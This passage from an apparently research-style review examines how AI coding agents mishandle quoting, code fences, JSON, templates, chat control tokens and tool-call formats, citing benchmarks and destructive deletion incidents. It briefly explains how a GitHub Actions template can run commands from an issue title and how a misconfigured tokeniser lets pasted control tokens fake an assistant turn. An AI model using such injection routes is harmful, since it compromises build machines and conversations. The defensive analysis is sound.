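| Qwen3-Coder | 41.8 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 40.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 49.0 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 52.6 |

The averages over the six models range only from 41.6 to 42.2 per cent. The warning worked best for Gemini, lowering its ratio by 3.9 points, but raised GLM's by 3.6. With 210 cases, a change of two points is about four cases, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

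The step-by-step test was also weak, because it added a request for reasoning to a prompt that still required minimal answers without explanations. Fang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped models write correct code but hardly helped them notice ambiguity, so models might not have done much better in a fairer test.

The failure of the explicit warning is harder to explain, since in QuoteBench one sentence about the extra parser recovered 30 points or more for six of the eight models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that emoticon confusion probably comes from how models represent symbols internally, which a prompt can only weakly influence. But the same result would be expected if many of the counted failures had nothing to do with emoticons, because a warning about emoticons doesn't supply the object the user left out. A baseline would help decide between these explanations.

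### Asking what the user meant

Jiang and colleagues attribute the better results of Claude and Qwen largely to asking the user about unclear symbols. Their counts only partly support this. Claude asked in 389 replies, about 2 per cent of its total. If all of those had been wrong answers instead, its confusion ratio would have risen from 34.2 to about 36.3 per cent, almost level with Qwen's. The other five models, including Qwen, asked only 97 times in total, so questions can't explain why Qwen came second.

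The set-up made questions unlikely, though, because the prompt called for short, preferably executable answers, and the program looked for a question only when a reply contained no valid code. The same models might ask more often in ordinary use, where a question about the tilde would have prevented the loss of the home directory.

### Evidence from outside the study

Willison (2025) quoted a message in which Claude explained to a user why Claude Code had deleted most of the files on their Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, and the last item is the home directory. The incident confirms how much damage a stray tilde can do, but Claude did not mention an emoticon and called the tilde an accidental inclusion without tracing where it came from.

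Nobody seems to have independently replicated the emoticon study. Promptfoo's *LLM Emoticon Confusion*, an entry in a database of model vulnerabilities, lists only the six models from the paper. Newer and larger models may do better, but nobody has published results for them on these cases.

Symbols are also common in the instructions that developers write for agents. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automated workflows on GitHub, found pictographic symbols such as ticks and crosses in 47.4 per cent of the instruction files. One file contained 171. Most of these symbols have their own character codes and no meaning in a shell, so they should be safer than a tilde or an asterisk. But the researchers found no earlier work that tested whether the symbols cause errors of interpretation, and they proposed testing this by running the same workflow with symbols and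 with plain words.

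## Code fences, templates and message markers in the wrong place

Code fences, placeholders and message markers separate one kind of text from another. Unlike emoticons, which only look like code, they are instructions to a program. They fail when they reach a program that isn't designed to handle them, or when text that only mentions them reaches a program that acts on them.

### Fences left in files and data

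A code fence is a line of at least three backticks or tildes that opens or closes a code block in Markdown. Code in a chat reply normally sits between fences, after an introductory sentence. If an agent writes the same reply into a source file, the fences and the sentence become part of the program.

Python raises a syntax error on a script wrapped in code fences, but Bash accepts the fences. It treats the first two backticks as an empty command substitution and the third as the start of another, which continues to the closing fence. Bash therefore runs the whole script inside a substitution and then tries to run the script's output as a command. If the opening fence has the usual `bash` label, that word also starts a second shell.

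A JSON parser stops at the first backtick. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that most early replies from a small language model in a mobile app had fences around the JSON. After the developers added "No markdown, no code fences" to the prompt, about 20 to 30 per cent still did. Many harnesses remove fences before parsing, which also hides the error from tests. The benchmark in *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) therefore scores validity twice, once on the repaired reply and once on the reply as the model wrote it.

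### Fences inside fences

Fences are harder to handle when the file is itself a Markdown document with code examples. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, describe a real request for a four-slide presentation as a Markdown file. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its whole answer in a fence and also put fences around the C examples inside it:

| Line | Text | Intended effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
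| 1 | Three backticks and `markdown` | Opens the file | Opens a code block |
| 19 | Three backticks and `c` | Opens a C example | None, because a closing fence cannot carry a label |
| 23 | Three backticks | Closes the C example | Closes the whole file |
| 95 | Three backticks | Closes the file | Opens a new code block |

In CommonMark, a widely used Markdown specification, a bare fence closes the open block if it has at least as many backticks as the opening fence. A program that extracts the first code block from this answer gets only lines 2 to 22, about half of the presentation. The rest still looks plausible on screen. Four backticks on line 1 would have prevented the error.

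Lee and Kang tested nine models on 2,160 prompts that required, forbade or did not mention an outer fence. In 38.0 per cent of the valid replies, the content passed its checks but the fences did not. When the prompt required an outer fence, 95.5 per cent of replies had faulty fences. Most of these faults have practical effects. Where the outer fence was too short but opening and closing fences matched in number, four Markdown renderers each visibly corrupted about 94 per cent of the replies, and three code-extraction programs failed on almost all of them.

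Seven newer models added an outer fence in only 0 to 6.4 per cent of replies when the prompt did not mention one, against 36.9 per cent for the original nine. When the prompt demanded one, six of the seven still failed at least 96 per cent of the time, while the seventh, Claude Sonnet 5, failed 34.7 per cent of the time. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose a long enough outer fence in 86.1 per cent of cases when the text inside contained three backticks in a row, but in only 6.2 per cent when it contained four, so it has probably learned to write four backticks rather than to count those in the text.

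Ordinary requests seldom cause the problem. Lee and Kang also took 248 requests for Markdown documents from public chat logs and gave them to 16 models. Faulty fences appeared in 1.97 per cent of the replies. The rate was 17.5 per cent when the model had wrapped its whole reply and 0.77 per cent when it had not.

### Code inside JSON

The same 16 models wrote valid JSON every time Lee and Kang asked for nested braces. An opening brace differs from a closing one, so a parser can keep track of the nesting. JSON's quotation marks, however, have the same weakness as backticks, and code is full of them. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an example from a harness that expects shell input in a JSON field. The model put C code into it:

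```
"keystrokes": "...FILE *f = fopen("model.bin", "rb");..."
```

The JSON string ends just before `model.bin`. The parser finds a letter where the syntax requires a comma or a closing brace, and the harness rejects the command. The researchers added a repair step that looks for the quotation mark followed by the next expected field and escapes all the quotation marks before it. They give no success rate for this repair, which depends on guessing where the string should have ended. Li and colleagues found that no guess is necessary if software does the escaping in the first place.

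*LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Aider, 2024) reports a test in which wrapping code in JSON made the code worse. In the figures that Willison (2024) quotes in a post of the same title, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 60.5 per cent of tasks when it returned code in Markdown and 54.1 per cent in JSON. DeepSeek-Coder V2 fell from 60.6 to 51.1 per cent, but one version of GPT-4o lost only 0.4 points. Escaping errors explained part of the loss, and the Aider article suggests that the burden of the format also made the models worse at solving the problems.

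Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with current models, although several studies from 2026 cover parts of it. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 309 tasks, both with ordinary JSON tool calls and with Python scripts that the models wrote to call the tools. The harness ran the scripts through a shell. Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, and GPT-5.6-Sol gained 10.6 points.

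GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini did about 20 to 27 points worse with the script, because they wrote `\n` where the script needed a real line break. `\n` is correct in a JSON string, but it is a syntax error between two lines of Python. Patel and colleagues suggest that a fix entered the training data between GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5, but this can't be right, because their list of models dates GPT-5 seven months before GPT-5.4-mini.

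The format can also affect reasoning. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking for JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown lowered the average accuracy of all six open-weight models tested, by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost nothing on average. These figures cover maths, science and logic problems, so they are only indirect evidence about code.

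A stricter interface can do more harm. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hard maths problems fell to 10 per cent when the interface forced it to answer with a function call, because the model filled in the arguments without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by nine points when the interface required only valid JSON, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Placeholders filled in or left empty

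A template is text with gaps, and a template engine fills them in. Jinja, which many prompt libraries support, and Liquid, the template language of the site generator Jekyll, both mark a gap with double braces. GitHub Actions, a build system, puts a dollar sign in front of the braces. Suppose an agent writes a Jekyll page that explains how to use Actions:

```
Tag the build with `${{ github.sha }}`.
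```

Jekyll runs Liquid before it formats the Markdown, so the backticks offer no protection. Liquid finds no variable named `github.sha` and inserts nothing:

```
Tag the build with `$`.
```

The site builds without an error. To keep the text intact, the agent would have had to put Liquid's "raw" tags around it.

Escaping braces is awkward because template languages use them differently. Python's format strings use single braces for a placeholder and double braces for a literal brace, so a developer who pastes a JSON example into a Python prompt template must double every brace. If the project later switches to Jinja, the doubled braces become placeholders.

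GitHub Actions inserts template values into a shell command before the shell starts. If an agent writes a workflow that prints an issue's title this way, any command in backticks in the title runs on the build machine. The QuoteBench wrapper has the same fault, but here a stranger can choose the text.

Agents can also leave placeholders unfilled. An agent may begin a letter with "Dear {{customer_name}}" and send it with an ordinary email tool. That tool has no template engine to fill in the name, so the customer receives the placeholder.

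No published test seems to measure how often agents make either error. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists related faults, such as an unclosed code block in a prompt, but does not count how often they occur.

### Chat templates and control tokens

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as user or assistant. A chat template, usually written in Jinja, joins the messages into one text for the model and adds control tokens that mark where each turn and tool call begins and ends. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The server that runs the model, rather than the harness, often looks for the tool-call markers in the output.

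Some models also label each message with a recipient. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model for personal devices in which the label marks a message as private reasoning, a call to a particular tool or a reply to the user. A wrong label could hide a finished answer or show the user the private reasoning.

Each control token is a single entry in the model's vocabulary, but it also has a written form made of ordinary characters. A tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model reads it, and a badly configured one converts the written form into the control token wherever it occurs. Someone who pastes part of a chat template into a question could then end their own turn halfway through, and the rest of the question could look like a message from the assistant. It is safer to produce control tokens only where the template puts them and to treat the same characters as plain text everywhere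 else.

A similar problem can occur in output when an agent explains a tool-call format and quotes the opening marker. A server that searches for that string may treat the explanation as a call. Prompt injection differs from these parsing failures because the model can obey an instruction hidden in the data even when every marker is in the right place.

A mistake in the template can disable tool calls almost completely. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, an open-source program for running models. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls from 4,000 requests, but vLLM produced only 218. The investigation found three causes:

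1. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The prompt stopped after the user's message, so the model carried on in plain text.
2. vLLM converted empty messages into lists, but Kimi's template expected strings. Jinja printed the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`.
3. Kimi's tool calls need an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. The model sometimes wrote `search:2`, probably because earlier messages contained identifiers in that form. vLLM's parser split the identifier at the full stop, found none and discarded the whole call.

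The first cause accounted for most of the failures. After the fixes, vLLM recognised 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid. The remaining errors included calls to tools that were not included in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting which tokens the model can generate.

### The same model at different hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* extends this test to other companies and programs that run Kimi K2. On 15 November 2025, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each and calculated the share of tool calls with valid arguments. For the version K2-0905, nine of the 16 entries scored above 96 per cent, six scored between 71.96 and 76.00, and one was in between. This gap suggests that the six low scores share a cause, perhaps that those companies and programs do not restrict the model's output to valid calls.

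The validity score counts only calls the server recognised, so a call written as plain text doesn't lower it. vLLM would have scored 88 per cent on its first run (218 of 248 recognised calls), more than the 76 per cent it scored after the fixes. Moonshot therefore also measures how closely each host agrees with its own service on when to call a tool, and treats 80 per cent as acceptable. All calls from the hosting company Groq were valid, but its agreement was only 69.52 per cent.

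Moonshot sells access to Kimi and used its own service as the standard, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. In 2026 Moonshot released a broader set of tests and wrote in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that differences between its service and other hosts were "widespread".

An independent study, *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found tool calls that came out as text. It ran 15 open-weight models in one harness, with local server software that included Ollama. Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model with 4 billion parameters, ended 64 of its 72 attempts with a reply in which Ollama recognised no tool call. Sixty of these replies were tool calls, often incomplete, with XML-like tags that this version of Ollama did not parse. The model used a recognised format in 202 of its 277 replies, so it was switching between formats.

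Nemotron 3 Nano completed none of the tasks. On the basic version, it still got a perfect score for obeying the tasks' rules, because it did too little to break any. The harness made the problem worse by ending each attempt at the first reply without a tool call, whereas a person in a chat could have asked the model to try again.

Even a format that the parser accepts can suit one model better than another. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write the same mouse and keyboard actions as native tool calls, Python function calls or JSON. Changing only this syntax shifted Kimi K3's score by 21.24 points on average. For Qwen3.8 Flash Next, switching from native calls to Python lowered its score by 2.10 points with one set of actions and raised it by 14.52 with another.

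Small formatting errors in the arguments can also make a tool call fail. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, the Qwen model gave the position of a click as `x=[780], y=[126]`, but the tool required numbers without brackets. The harness allowed three attempts but didn't report the error. All three were invalid, so the model scored zero without clicking anything.

### Messages to the user sent through a tool

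An agent can also put a message for the user into a tool call:

```
echo "Done. The `date` field now works."
```

The harness returns the output to the model, and the user may see only a note that a command ran. Bash also runs `date`, as in the GitHub comment, so the message is wrong even if the user opens the output.

Messages to the user can also end up in code comments. The comment `# Changed to UTC, as you asked` has no effect on a Python program, but it stays in the file and confuses later readers who didn't make the request. JSON has no comments, so the same line makes a JSON file invalid. A Bash comment ends at the end of the line, so if the explanation continues on the next line without a `#`, Bash runs it as a command.

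Published copies of the system prompt for Claude Code from 2025 contain an instruction not to use Bash or code comments to communicate with the user, and a statement that the user sees all text outside tool calls. There seem to be no published figures on how often agents break such a rule.

The rule does not suit every harness. A plain-text summary would be the right way to end in a chat window, but in AGIBenchmark a model had to finish by calling a tool named `finish`. An ordinary closing message counted as a failure even if the work was correct. Of the 165 attempts that ended with a text-only reply, 67 had a misformatted tool call and 98 had other text, including final summaries.

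## Whether these failures are slips or mistakes

An agent makes a slip when it knows the right quoting for a shell but writes something else, and a mistake when it has a false idea of how the shell treats quotation marks. Both can produce the same command, but they need different remedies. A reminder of which shell is running may prevent a slip, but it does not help an agent that has the shell's rules wrong.

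Researchers who study spreadsheets have the same difficulty. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), which discusses Reason's scheme, warns that errors of planning and memory probably leave few traces in the finished file. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) adds that it would have to be established whether people can apply the scheme reliably to finished spreadsheets. Both concerns extend to logged commands, which are also finished products. With a model, however, an experimenter can repeat the task with one condition changed, and the model will have no memory of the previous attempt.

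### Five tests

| Test | Expected result for a slip | Expected result for a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model succeed at the same task elsewhere? | Yes, because it has the skill | Only where its faulty rule happens to work |
| Does naming the mode restore success? | Usually, because a reminder is enough | No, because the model still applies the wrong rule |
| Does more reasoning help? | Yes, as care does for people | Little, unless the model can work out the right rule |
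| Does added knowledge help? | Little, because the model already has it | Yes, if the advice supplies the missing rule |
| Does the model notice the error unprompted? | Often, because the result differs from what it set out to do | Rarely, because the action went to plan |

Each test can mislead. If nothing in the prompt identified the shell, naming it gives the model new information rather than just a reminder. Extra reasoning may prevent a slip, but it may also let the model work out a rule it did not have ready. Advice that repeats a rule the model already knows can act as a reminder. A pattern across several tests is therefore better evidence than any one result.

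### Four cases in QuoteBench

The experiment with the added shell supplies results for four of the tests, because Li and colleagues varied the command path, the description of it, the effort setting and the advice. It can't show whether the models would have noticed their errors, since they never saw the results of their commands. The failures fall into four groups:

| Case | Example | Effect of more effort | Effect of escaping advice | Closest term |
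|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt never mentions the extra parser | Six models measured at every effort level | Changes of at most 5.4 points | Not tested | Latent condition |
| The prompt mentions it, and the model copes only with more effort | Claude Opus 4.8 | From 39.3 to 94.6 per cent | +7.1 points | Slip |
| The prompt mentions it, and the model needs advice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | From 23.2 to 64.3 per cent at best | +25.0 points | Rule-based mistake |
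| The prompt mentions it, and neither effort nor advice helps | Qwen3.5-27B | None | +1.8 points | Knowledge-based mistake, or a missing skill |

When the prompt leaves out the extra parser, most of the failures are not the model's errors. Li and colleagues ran the commands through ShellCheck, which checks shell scripts for faults. It flagged only 34.6 per cent of the commands that failed because of the wrapper, since each was well formed on its own.

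*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains that Reason separates active failures, which are errors or violations by frontline workers, from latent failures, such as poor management decisions or flawed technological design. Reason later preferred the term "latent condition" to "latent failure". An unescaped boundary fits the description of a latent condition well, because a developer builds it in and it causes no trouble while commands contain only plain words, but it does damage when an agent writes ordinary Bash.

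Opus 4.8's failures look like slips. It failed most tasks at the lowest effort and passed nearly all of them at the highest, with no new information in the prompt. The model may instead have worked out the escaping afresh each time, which would make its low-effort failures knowledge-based mistakes. The small effect of the advice counts against this, because supplying the rule in the prompt should have helped more if the model lacked it.

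Sonnet 4.6's failures fit the description of a rule-based mistake less neatly, since effort also helped. But effort never raised its score above 64.3 per cent, while advice raised it to 82.1 per cent, so it probably lacked a rule or applied the ordinary Bash rule where it no longer held. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the description more closely, since effort did not help it and advice raised its score by 12.5 points, though that gain is only seven tasks.

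Qwen3.5-27B shows why success elsewhere isn't enough to identify a slip. It passed 48 of the 56 tasks without the wrapper, so it could use a good deal of Bash. But writing for two parsers requires an additional skill, and the description, the reasoning and the advice all failed to elicit it. *Thinking is Bad* similarly says that people without considerable expertise lack the rules that the scheme presupposes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did even worse when the prompt mentioned the wrapper, but it returned identical replies at all four effort settings, so the effort test was never really applied to it.

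The labels "slip" and "mistake" apply to a model on a particular task, at a particular setting. Models that recovered well on JSON did poorly at finding files by pattern, even with the wrapper mentioned.

### How many faults lie in the harness

QuoteBench cannot measure how often a developer's error, rather than a model's, causes failures in practice. Some evidence comes from *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, for which Zhang, Dai and colleagues read 3,864 bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all closed by 12 December 2025, and assigned each a root cause and a location.

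Model behaviour was the root cause of 385 bugs, or 10.0 per cent. Faults in connections to other services (21.4 per cent) and in configuration (15.9 per cent) were more common. The part of the tool that manages tool calls contained 37.6 per cent of the bugs, and the part that runs commands contained 25.0 per cent. Only 6.4 per cent were in the part that handles the model's reasoning and planning.

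These figures probably understate the model's share. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers report failures that stop their work but often tolerate or correct poor output. The researchers also counted a wrong answer as a possible bug only if the tool produced it consistently, which would exclude many slips. They inferred each bug's location from the report, without reproducing the bug.

Few of the bugs are directly about quoting. The category for mishandled shell syntax has 23 reports, and more quoting bugs may be among the 118 reports about incompatible shells or the 45 about badly formatted arguments. The study is therefore stronger evidence that harnesses have many faults than that they have many unescaped boundaries. The Windows records that Yang and colleagues collected are more specific evidence about boundaries.

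### Strong habits

Many of the human slips Reason described are habit intrusions. A similar tendency would not be surprising in language models, which are trained to predict the next word. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that their failures make more sense in light of this training task.

An experiment from the same year resembles a mode error closely. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put a line like this at the top of a Python program:

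```
len, print = print, len
```

The line swaps two built-in functions, so that `print` measures the length of something and `len` displays it. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code and made two versions of each, one that respected the swap and one that ignored it. Every model assigned a higher probability to the version that ignored the swap, for every function. In some families, including the original GPT-3 models, this bias was stronger in larger models.

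Chat models had to choose the correct one of the two versions. OpenAI's models were right less than 4 per cent of the time and Anthropic's 10 to 18 per cent. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the models must have favoured the familiar version.

That makes the error look like a habit intrusion, but it fails the test of naming the mode, because the swap was in the prompt and further hints over several rounds of conversation did not help GPT-4. The error may be closer to a rule-based mistake, since the program looks familiar but the usual rule no longer applies. Strong habits can produce either kind of error, so evidence of a habit does not show which kind this is.

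Current models do much better when the prompt states an unusual rule. In QuoteBench, GPT-5.6-sol adapted its escaping to whichever wrapper the prompt described. But Claude Sonnet 5 usually uses a fence of four backticks, which suggests that habits persist.

### Consistent and random errors

Repeating a task many times gives another clue. A model with a wrong rule should make the same error each time, whereas a model that slips should usually be right. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided model errors along roughly these lines. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error into bias, a steady pull towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between answers. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

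```
error = bias² + variance
error-incoherence = variance / error
```

For models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, this share rose with the length of the reasoning. Even among attempts at the same question, it was higher in the longer ones, although accuracy was similar. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the share for all but Sonnet 4. So long reasoning may be a sign that the model is having difficulty, but a larger budget may still help.

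Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller random share on easy questions and, less clearly, a larger one on the hardest. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute what this result means. Let p be the share of samples that give the correct answer and m the share that give the model's most common answer. For multiple-choice questions, they show that the terms are approximately:

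```
error             ≈ (1 - p) L
bias²             ≈ (m - p) L
variance          ≈ (1 - m) L
error-incoherence ≈ (1 - m) / (1 - p)
```

L is a constant that cancels out. If a model answers correctly eight times out of nine, p and m are both 8/9 and the score is 1, the maximum, so a mostly correct model counts as completely incoherent. If it gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct one once, p is 1/9, m is 8/9 and the score is only 0.125.

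That objection is serious if the score is used to measure how erratic a model is, but less serious if it is used to study what kind of errors remain. The model that is right eight times out of nine plainly can answer the question, so its one failure does look like a slip. Larger models could make fewer slips even as slips make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

Graham and colleagues also calculated how often a model wrongly answers a question it usually gets right. They call this the lapse rate, although it has nothing to do with memory and is closer to a measure of slips. The rate was lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families they examined.

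Random errors need not be slips. A model that doesn't know the answer and guesses evenly among three options scores 0.94 on the measure that Hägele and colleagues used. Graham and colleagues add that answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. The emoticon requests that didn't say what to delete could easily have caused this kind of variation. A consistent error can also be a slip, since a strong enough habit may intrude every time.

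Measuring the lapse rate in QuoteBench would require many replies to each task, but the main results use only one reply per task. Opus 4.8's compensation varied noticeably between the repeated sets of replies, which suggests that some of its failures were random.

### Whether models notice their own errors

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated errors a model can't correct from errors it can correct but doesn't, by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own answer. After the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", one model corrected "The answer is 3" when the user had written it but let it stand as its own answer.

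Tsui calls this difference the blind spot and calculates it from the model's accuracy in the two conditions:

```
blind spot = 1 - (accuracy after own error / accuracy after user's error)
```

The average blind spot for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent. That word contains no information about the error, so the models must already have had the knowledge to correct it, as in a slip.

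But Tsui planted those errors. A separate test used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so natural errors look much less like slips than planted ones do.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Most examples in ordinary fine-tuning data contain no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait", whereas data from reasoning models contain many. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the self-correction blind spot by 76.0 per cent, so current reasoning models may have a smaller blind spot. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that such training improves self-correction but does not explain why producing a token should make an error in it harder to detect.

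The results an agent gets back from its tools can also reveal an error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how well six models use these results by introducing faults into them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the call had worked. A prompt to check every result, tested on two of the models, made no measurable difference.

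The faults came from the tools, and the models were older or smaller, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Still, an agent is in a similar position when a Bash command silently loses a word, because the result looks normal but the content is wrong. Failing to notice such an error is weak evidence of a mistake rather than a slip, since a person who had slipped could miss it too.

Errors on a screen are easier to see. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. One agent meant to enter a departure airport on an airline's website but typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar. This error closely resembles typing text into vi's command mode, and the agent recognised it on the next step, as a person might.

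The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help, and in 553 of those cases they visibly recognised the problem. Recovery took a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three on the web. Duan and colleagues also found 200 pairs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another of the same type. A person who has corrected a false belief should not repeat the error, so the repetition suggests slips. But an agent can recover by finding another route to its goal, without correcting a false belief.

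### The dispute over intention

One objection to saying that language models make slips is that the distinction between slips and mistakes depends on intention. If a model has no intention apart from the text it produces, the text cannot depart from what the model intended, and the distinction does not apply.

One reply is that agents often record an intention. In the June Cursor case, the agent described its command as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", but the command emptied the C: drive.

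However, the description is also output and may not reflect what produced the command. In two studies that Kraishan cites, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer while omitting the cue that determined it, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models' explanations include the hints that influenced their answers only part of the time. A description could guide the command only if the model wrote it first; otherwise it can only summarise the command.

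In the June case, the user's request and the folder's path in the command both support the description. It would be unreasonable to think the agent was trying to erase the drive. The log is therefore good evidence of the agent's goal, whatever one thinks about the model's inner life.

The log is much weaker evidence of how the agent meant to carry out its goal than of the goal itself. An agent that set out to delete one folder could still have held a false belief about quotation marks. It would then have carried out a faulty plan as intended, which is a mistake rather than a slip. To identify the error as a slip, we would also need the log to show that the agent intended the correct quoting.

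A second objection is that people slip because they forget which mode is active or get distracted, whereas a model has its whole context available whenever it writes a token. On this view, if a model gets the quoting wrong when the name of the shell is in its prompt, it must not know the right quoting.

The experiments suggest that information can be available to a model without affecting its output. Opus 4.8's success more than doubled across effort settings, even though the prompt stayed the same. In Tsui's test, the error was in the context both times, but the models' response depended on whose turn contained it. Agents can also lose information in long sessions, because harnesses shorten the context to save space. Zhang and colleagues list 38 bugs in which this process removed critical information, which is perhaps the closest an agent comes to a lapse.

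An error could count as a slip if the same model, with the same knowledge, usually does the task correctly when the mode is made clear or it has more room to reason. This definition avoids the question of inner intentions. It loses part of what Norman and Reason meant by "slip" but keeps the part that predicts which remedies will work.

In the July Cursor log, the agent tried to delete a temporary folder and put a backslash before each inner quotation mark in the command. It may have known that cmd does not treat the backslash as an escape character and written the Bash form out of habit, which would be a slip, or it may have believed that cmd follows the same rule as Bash, which would be a mistake. Both would produce the same command, so the command alone cannot establish which occurred.

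The agent's reaction also doesn't show whether this was a slip or a mistake. It concluded that the clean-up had failed, which it could have done in either case. In June, the agent did blame the quoting, but only after many error messages had strongly hinted at it.

Models from several companies have written similar commands, so the error is probably not purely random, but either a shared habit or a shared false belief could explain it. To tell which, an experimenter would have to give the model the July task repeatedly in a disposable copy of Windows, with and without a sentence naming both shells, and then with the escaping rule added. If naming the shells were enough to correct the quoting, the July command would look like a slip. If the model kept writing the backslashes until the prompt explained the rule, a false belief about cmd would be more likely.

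## Interfaces that remove the second meaning

A developer choosing between a reminder and a lesson in quoting needs to know whether the July command was a slip or a mistake. The distinction matters much less if the developer can change the interface so that the folder's path never passes through a shell.

### Fewer modes for people

Norman's 1983 paper on design rules gives three ways to reduce mode errors. A designer can avoid modes, mark them clearly, or give each mode different commands so that a command entered in the wrong mode does no harm.

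Gypsy, a text editor that Tesler helped create at Xerox in the 1970s, had no modes. In Bravo, an earlier Xerox editor, typing "edit" in command mode selected everything, deleted it and inserted the letter t. Digital Seams' *The Gypsy document editor* explains that this accident could not happen in Gypsy because users typed straight into the document. Tesler found that the modeless design was also simpler to program, because a single loop could check what the user had just done and respond.

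If an interface needs a second mode, the designer can make it a quasimode, Raskin's name for a mode that lasts only while the user holds a key down. DePaul University's *Modes* also calls this a spring-loaded mode. People rarely forget that they are pressing a key, so they are less likely to lose track of the mode. Shift and caps lock both produce capitals, but only Shift is a quasimode.

Sellen and colleagues tested this idea with their simulated version of vi. They chose vi for its reputation for mode errors, citing a 1984 study by Poller and Garter. Twelve experienced vi users and twelve novices inserted the same text after each of 75 capitalised words, while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds with another task. They switched modes with the usual keys in some rounds, and in others held down a piano pedal to insert text and released it to move the cursor.

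With the pedal, both groups made significantly fewer mode errors, finished sooner and needed less time to resume after an interruption. The method of switching accounted for 11 to 16 per cent of the variation in mode errors, depending on whether the researchers counted unnecessary presses of Escape. But the pedal also introduced a new kind of error, because people sometimes pressed a letter key a fraction of a second before their foot had moved. Sellen and colleagues counted these cases separately, as timing problems.

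The pedal experiment kept both modes and changed only how people switched between them. Evidence for removing a mode altogether is weaker. In *A Comparative Study of vi and Emacs*, Knottenbelt timed twelve students on common editing tasks. Emacs, unlike vi, has no separate mode for inserting text. The six novices were faster with Emacs and needed less help, but the six regular users showed no significant difference. The two editors differ in many other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of modes.

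A forcing function is stricter than a quasimode because it makes the wrong action impossible, even if the user forgets or isn't paying attention. *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a University of New Mexico course for health workers, gives the example of cars that lurched when drivers shifted out of park. Drivers now have to press the brake before the lever will move. *What Is Mistake-Proofing?* describes filing cabinets in which opening one drawer locks the others.

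### One commit message through three safer interfaces

Suppose an agent has to commit a change with this message:

```
Fix "no date" crash in `parse_date`
```

With an ordinary Bash tool and double quotes, both the shell and JSON need escapes:

```
{"command": "git commit -m \"Fix \\\"no date\\\" crash in \\`parse_date\\`\""}
```

That takes twelve backslashes. If the agent forgets the two pairs before the backticks, Bash runs `parse_date` and the name disappears from the message. Single quotes would also work here, but not for a message that contains an apostrophe.

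A safer method is to write the message to a file and give Git the file's name. The agent makes two tool calls, one to a file-writing tool and one to Bash:

```
write_file  {"path": "/tmp/message.txt", "content": "Fix \"no date\" crash in `parse_date`"}
bash        {"command": "git commit -F /tmp/message.txt"}
```

Bash still parses the command, but the command now contains only a file name. The two remaining backslashes are for JSON. Git reads the message from the file and removes only trailing spaces and surplus blank lines.

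The harness can also offer a tool that starts programs directly, with each argument as a separate item in a list:

```
run  {"program": "git", "arguments": ["commit", "-m", "Fix \"no date\" crash in `parse_date`"]}
```

The harness decodes the JSON and passes the list to the operating system, which starts Git without a shell, so the backticks remain ordinary characters throughout.

Finally, a developer could build a tool just for commits that accepts plain text instead of JSON. The whole input is then the message itself:

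```
Fix "no date" crash in `parse_date`
```

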